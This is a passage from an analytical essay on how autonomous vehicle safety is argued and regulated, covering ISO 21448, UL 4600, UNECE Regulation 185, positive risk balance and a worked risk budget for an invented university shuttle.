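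The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but can't cope with its surroundings. It lists two causes: an incomplete specification, like the table without scooters, and equipment that isn't capable enough, like a camera that loses a pedestrian in low sun. It also divides scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples from the shuttle.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
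|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses well ahead in dry weather | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van |
| Unknown | Students walk past in fancy dress | Software predicts a scooter rider's path as if she were walking |

The closed model contains only known scenarios. Developers address known hazards by improving the vehicle or narrowing its ODD, and they search for unknown ones with test drives and simulation. They stop when they can argue that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazards is acceptable. Discovering a hazard doesn't by itself reduce the risk, as Waymo's flooded car showed.

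The argument is weakest for unknown hazards, because nobody can measure them directly. Birkemeyer and colleagues reported that the standard has no metric for completeness, and Koopman and Widen add that it presumes developers can make their specifications complete enough before deployment. Developers also choose their own acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. Wagner and Carlan (2024) observe in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that how much risk counts as unreasonable depends on the organisation's appetite for it.

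Koopman and Widen also criticise the industry's habit of judging hazards one at a time. If each of the shuttle's 40 scenario types caused 5 harmful scenes per billion (an invented figure), each might seem negligible, but together they would cause 200 per billion. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding them up.

### Safety cases and their indicators

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, strongly recommends adding up the risks. Its main requirement is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers divide a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each directly with evidence. The shuttle's safety case might start from "the shuttle is safe enough on the loop by day" and work down to "the shuttle stops for a scooter rider who crosses its path", which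 test results would support.

The standard contains long lists of things for developers to consider, which help them notice what their model leaves out. But its definition of "safe" refers back to the safety case, so a developer writes both the criterion and the argument for meeting it. Widen and Koopman, who was one of the standard's principal authors, point out how much latitude this gives developers.

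Developers also have to keep checking the argument after the vehicle goes into service. Wagner and Carlan, of the safety company Edge Case Research, distinguish evidence, which supports a claim, from safety performance indicators, which show that a claim may be false. Lagging indicators measure harm or near harm, such as crashes, while leading indicators measure earlier signs that engineers can use to predict harm, such as perception failures.

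The shuttle example shows why the university needs both. Its invented detector is claimed to miss 1 excursion in every 40,000 scenes, so at 12,000 scenes a month the university should expect 0.3 missed excursions a month. If the claim is true, two or more in a month should happen only about 4% of the time, so two is a sensible threshold for a review. If scooters then became as common as in the earlier example, the detector would miss about one excursion a day, and the count would reach two within days. At that rate, if 1 in 1,000 missed excursions injured somebody, the first injury would come after nearly three years on average.

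The faster indicator requires someone to review scenes in which the detector raised no alarm. Without that review, the university would count zero missed excursions every month, however many the detector missed, and its safety case would appear very strong.

SACE, the University of York's 2022 guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments, gives more attention to the model's boundary. Developers first define and justify the operating context. At a later stage, they have to show how the system will keep the risk low outside that context. Koopman and Widen defend the same requirement. A pilot can decide not to fly into a storm, but a vehicle without a driver has to enforce its own limits. It may have to refuse a trip, and it needs a safe response if an unforeseen event suddenly puts it outside its ODD.

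Aviation guidance concentrates on the data. In 2024 the European regulator, EASA, published guidance on machine learning that requires datasets to be complete and representative. "Complete" there means that the data sufficiently cover the operational design domain, so it is closer to coverage than to completeness. The requirement still matters in practice. For example, the runway pictures used by Dario and colleagues had no record of the weather, so nobody could show that they covered the permitted weather.

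### What the law requires

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for fully driverless vehicles, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the world's first. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles and recognise one another's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation for countries such as the United States, which decide separately how much of it to adopt, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

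Regulation No. 185 was adopted in June, and on 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified governments that they had six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect in late January 2027. UN News (2026) had put the wait for it to take effect at roughly a month.

Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they show this through a safety case and an audited safety management system, not by passing a fixed set of tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft rules had no single performance threshold either. Manufacturers also have to monitor vehicles in service and report what they find.

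This is a reasonable way to regulate an open environment, since a fixed test would become another closed list. But it lets manufacturers set much of the standard by which they are judged. A proposed amendment to the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, without treating any one approach as better.

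The texts also lack a common way to describe an ODD, so two manufacturers may describe the same road differently, which makes it harder to compare what they left out. GlobalAutoRegs lists ODD description and remote assistance among the items the original versions did not address, and the safety-case requirements among those that need improvement. The working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

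European Union type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require documentation that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks "in the relevant scenarios" and throughout its lifetime. The regulation includes criteria for checking that the safety concept addresses those scenarios, but the word "relevant" still leaves room to omit one. The rules also give an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which manufacturers may replace with another measure.

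At 4,200 hours a year, that target would allow the shuttle about one death every 2,400 years. The university would need to run it for about 30 million hours, or 7,100 years, without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the target. Such a target can guide a design, but a single operator can't test it directly.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles under which authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them. A vehicle's authorisation also specifies the locations and circumstances in which it may drive itself, which gives its operational design domain (ODD) legal force.

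The EU's AI Act applies to many other kinds of system and leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle law. Its duties depend on a system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies. Providers of high-risk systems must address known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. A provider can limit its work by stating a narrow purpose, but the misuse rule still requires it to consider what people are likely to do outside that purpose.

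Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI*, object that the Act's definition of AI is so broad that a sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules could qualify. More importantly, they rightly point out that much of the difficulty in showing that an automated vehicle is safe comes from the open context, and remains whether its software is learned or written by hand.

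### Safer than which driver?

Many of these rules rely on a comparison with people. The car industry often uses positive risk balance, the criterion that automated driving should cause less harm overall than human driving. A German ethics commission recommended it in 2017, along with other conditions such as not choosing crash victims by their personal characteristics. Koopman and Widen observe that the industry usually adopts the risk balance without the other conditions.

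The result depends on which drivers the company chooses for comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who are drunk, exhausted or distracted do a tenth of the driving and cause half of the injuries. The other drivers then have 56% of the average injury rate. A car with 30% fewer injuries than average would satisfy a positive risk balance, but it would be about 26% more dangerous than those other drivers. A rule based on a competent and careful driver sets a much higher standard than one based on the average.

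An average can also hide a change in who gets hurt.

| Yearly injuries in a city (invented) | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 80 | 30 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

The total falls by 30%, but injuries to people outside the cars double. A regulator who looked only at the total would miss the increase. Waymo's published results don't show this pattern, since its cars also had fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

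Koopman and Widen give several cases in which total harm is a poor guide. In one, in San Francisco, a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which also struck her. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath. One such event barely changes the average harm over millions of miles, but few people would accept a human driver moving off without checking where the injured person was. The company's good average would not be much of a defence.

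The city's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. None definitively led to an injury, so an injury count would omit them, but delaying a fire engine puts other people in more danger. Robotaxis could also attract passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. Total injuries might then rise even if every robotaxi drove more safely than a person.

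A supporter of risk balance can reply that human drivers make all these mistakes too, as Koopman and Widen acknowledge. If a vehicle with some strange faults would prevent many deaths, keeping it off the road until the faults are gone would lead to more deaths. This is a strong argument against requiring perfection, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place, because the company can often correct the fault or avoid the situation while the rest of the service continues. US practice partly reflects this, since NHTSA acts on specific defects and patterns of incidents and has not historically weighed them against a vehicle's overall benefit. Waymo's recalls therefore went ahead even though its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

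It seems best to treat lower average risk as necessary but not sufficient. The shuttle should cause less harm than the transport it replaces, and its operator should also show that no group faces much more risk and that no serious known fault remains uncorrected.

### The shuttle's risk budget

Suppose the university sets a target of at most 10 harmful scenes per 100 million, where harm means an injury. At that limit, a shuttle that meets 400 scenes a day on 350 days a year would injure someone about once in 71 years. The designers can divide the total of 10 according to what the detector does. The frequencies below come from the invented detector in the earlier example, and the chances of harm are also invented.

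| What happens | Out of 40,000 scenes | Chance of harm each time | Harmful scenes per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scene, no alarm | 39,580 | 1 in 100 million | 1.0 |
| False alarm and a needless stop | 400 | 1 in 1 million | 1.0 |
| Detected excursion and a fallback | 19 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.8 |
| Missed excursion | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 |
| Total | 40,000 | | 9.2 (before rounding) |

The shuttle just meets its target. Detected excursions contribute most to the total, but the designers can learn about them by staging emergency stops with dummies, at different speeds and with traffic behind. They know much less about missed excursions. If they can't justify their estimate of the chance of harm and set it to 1, that row rises from 2.5 to 2,500. The total is then about 250 times the target, and no reduction in the other rows can bring it within the limit.

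Whether the closure is acceptable therefore depends on the missed excursions, although they are not the largest row. The other rows account for 6.7 of the 10 harmful scenes allowed. The total stays within the target only if the chance of harm in a missed excursion is below about 1 in 770. The example proof in the previous section assumed that 1 in 100 scenes outside the model would lead to harm. At that rate, missed excursions alone would cause 25 harmful scenes per 100 million.

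The university can't realistically establish 1 in 770 by waiting. It would need about 2,300 missed excursions without an injury to be 95% confident. At three or four a year, that would take more than 650 years, and somebody would have to find each of them in the recordings. The designers need an argument that applies to whatever the shuttle meets. For example, they could argue that a low speed and a soft front make serious injury unlikely, whether the shuttle meets a scooter, a dog or something nobody has thought of.

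The number of missed excursions is uncertain too. A detector that caught only 29% of excursions would bring the total to almost four times the target, even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. The missing-mass estimate behind the 20 excursions could also be off by a third or more. Presenting the result as "9.2, which is below 10" would hide these uncertainties. The designers should show a range for each row and mark which figures come from measurements.

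### What a clean record supports

A few years without injuries would add little to the university assessor's confidence that the shuttle meets its target harm rate. She can check this with conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method that Zhao and colleagues applied to road testing. Suppose she is 90% confident, from the design and earlier tests, that the shuttle's harm rate is at most a tenth of the target. After one year and 140,000 scenes without harm, her confidence that it meets the target is only 90.1%. Reaching 95% would take 59 years, or about 234 years if she started at 50%.

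She could use the average harm rate instead of her confidence in the target. Let θ be her prior confidence that the rate is no more than ε. The least favourable belief about the remaining 1 − θ puts the rate close to 1/n, where n is the number of clean scenes. A much higher rate would probably have caused an injury already, and a much lower one would do little harm. Her average estimate is then at most about

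ε + (1 − θ) / (θen)

where e is about 2.718. With θ = 90% and ε at a tenth of the target, this falls below the target after roughly 450,000 scenes, or just over three years.

With the same belief and the same clean record, the shuttle therefore meets the average criterion after three years and the confidence criterion after 59. Both calculations are correct. After three years, in the least favourable case, there is still about a 4% chance that the shuttle is around 22 times more dangerous than the target allows. That chance is acceptable under the average criterion because the other 96% offsets it, but the confidence criterion is meant to guard against it. The university has to choose between the criteria before it looks at the record, or it may be tempted to choose the one that leads to permission sooner.

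Both calculations also assume independent scenes and no changes to the shuttle or the campus, which is unlikely to hold for three years.

### Six criteria and their loopholes

The standards and laws differ in form, but most of what they require of a closed model falls under six criteria.

| Criterion | Where it appears | How to meet it on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Written assumptions | All of them in some form | Write "road users behave reasonably", which no event clearly contradicts |
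| Evidence that the list is nearly complete | ISO 21448, SACE and, for data, EASA | Use categories so broad that nothing new appears |
| Detectable departures | SACE directly; UL 4600 and the UN rules partly, through monitoring in service | Test the detector only on strange scenes its builders collected |
| Limited harm from undetected departures | Usually only as part of the total risk | Enter a low chance of harm without evidence |
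| A working fallback | SACE and the UN rules | Demonstrate a stop on an empty test track |
| Revision as the world changes | UL 4600 and the UN rules | Collect reports but set no threshold for action |

Limited harm from undetected departures, the criterion that decided the shuttle's budget, receives the least separate attention. A developer can satisfy the other five criteria rather well and still not know what happens when the detector misses a departure. Assessors should ask for a separate figure for this harm and the reason for believing it.

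Definitions of acceptability also differ in which harms they count and how they set the acceptable level of risk. ISO 26262 counts only harm to people, whereas UL 4600 includes damage to property and the environment and injury to animals. Koopman and Widen would add legal and ethical constraints. The EU offers an indicative number, the UN rules compare the system with a careful driver, and UL 4600 lets the safety case define what is acceptable. A shuttle that blocked an ambulance every month could pass or fail depending on which definition the university used.

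Several gaps remain between the evidence engineers collect and the claim they want to make. Nolte, Salem and colleagues describe work by Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, who trace doubt about safety claims to the environment, to what the sensors observe and to the system itself. For a learned component, developers have to justify the data, the model's measured performance and the description of the component's inputs. Good performance can't make up for an incomplete input description.

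Even a correct performance figure is hard to turn into a risk. Researchers cited by Nolte, Salem and colleagues call for urgent work on connecting the scores of AI models with the safety of whole systems. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, assumes that developers have already analysed the vehicle's safety and written its requirements. The shuttle's budget has the same gap. "The detector catches 95% of excursions" describes the software, but the university wants to know how many people the shuttle will injure, and the budget connects the two with invented chances of harm.

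Revision can also be a formality. Wagner and Carlan want a violated claim to trigger action, which may mean grounding the fleet while engineers look for the cause. This is a much stronger requirement than a duty to report, but it works only if the person who sees the indicator has the authority to stop the service and won't lose her job for doing so.

### Who decides, and who takes the risk?

The developer makes most of the early decisions, because it chooses the categories, the target and the evidence, and it has an interest in the closure being judged acceptable. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out that regulation requires a safety argument for type approval, and that producing one reduces a company's legal risk. Companies therefore have a good reason to write safety arguments, but they may write them mainly for a future court case rather than to find out whether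 the vehicle is safe.

A regulator can correct for this only if it has the time and skill to examine the argument. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposes giving the regulator a summary report, because the full safety cases "may be impractical to scrutinise". That is realistic, but the developer would be summarising its own case, and anything missing from the full safety case would be even harder to notice in the summary. An independent assessor could read the full safety case and choose some of the tests herself. For the shuttle, she might start with the row for missed excursions.

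The risk of deploying an autonomous vehicle falls on the people who share the road with it, rather than on those who approve it. Wagner and Carlan accept that a company can't have enough crash data before deployment to be highly confident of a low crash rate. They recommend relying on careful engineering, testing, a good safety culture and feedback from vehicles in service. A company probably couldn't begin any other way. But the feedback comes from streets where people are walking and cycling, so the company gets the missing evidence by exposing them to the risk.

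The exposure may also be uneven. Of the 74 incidents the San Francisco fire department reported, 11 were near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district has some of the city's busiest emergency services, which may partly explain the number, but the people who live there bear the delays whatever the cause, and most of them had no say in where the companies tested.

The UK's Act gives road users a modest role by requiring the government to consult organisations that represent them when it writes its safety principles. The university could do more on its small loop by publishing the shuttle's budget, including the figures it can't support, and discussing the route and speed with people who cross the loop every day. Passengers get a ride in return for the risk and can decide not to board, but a student whose lecture hall is across the loop has to cross in front of the shuttle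 and gets nothing from it.
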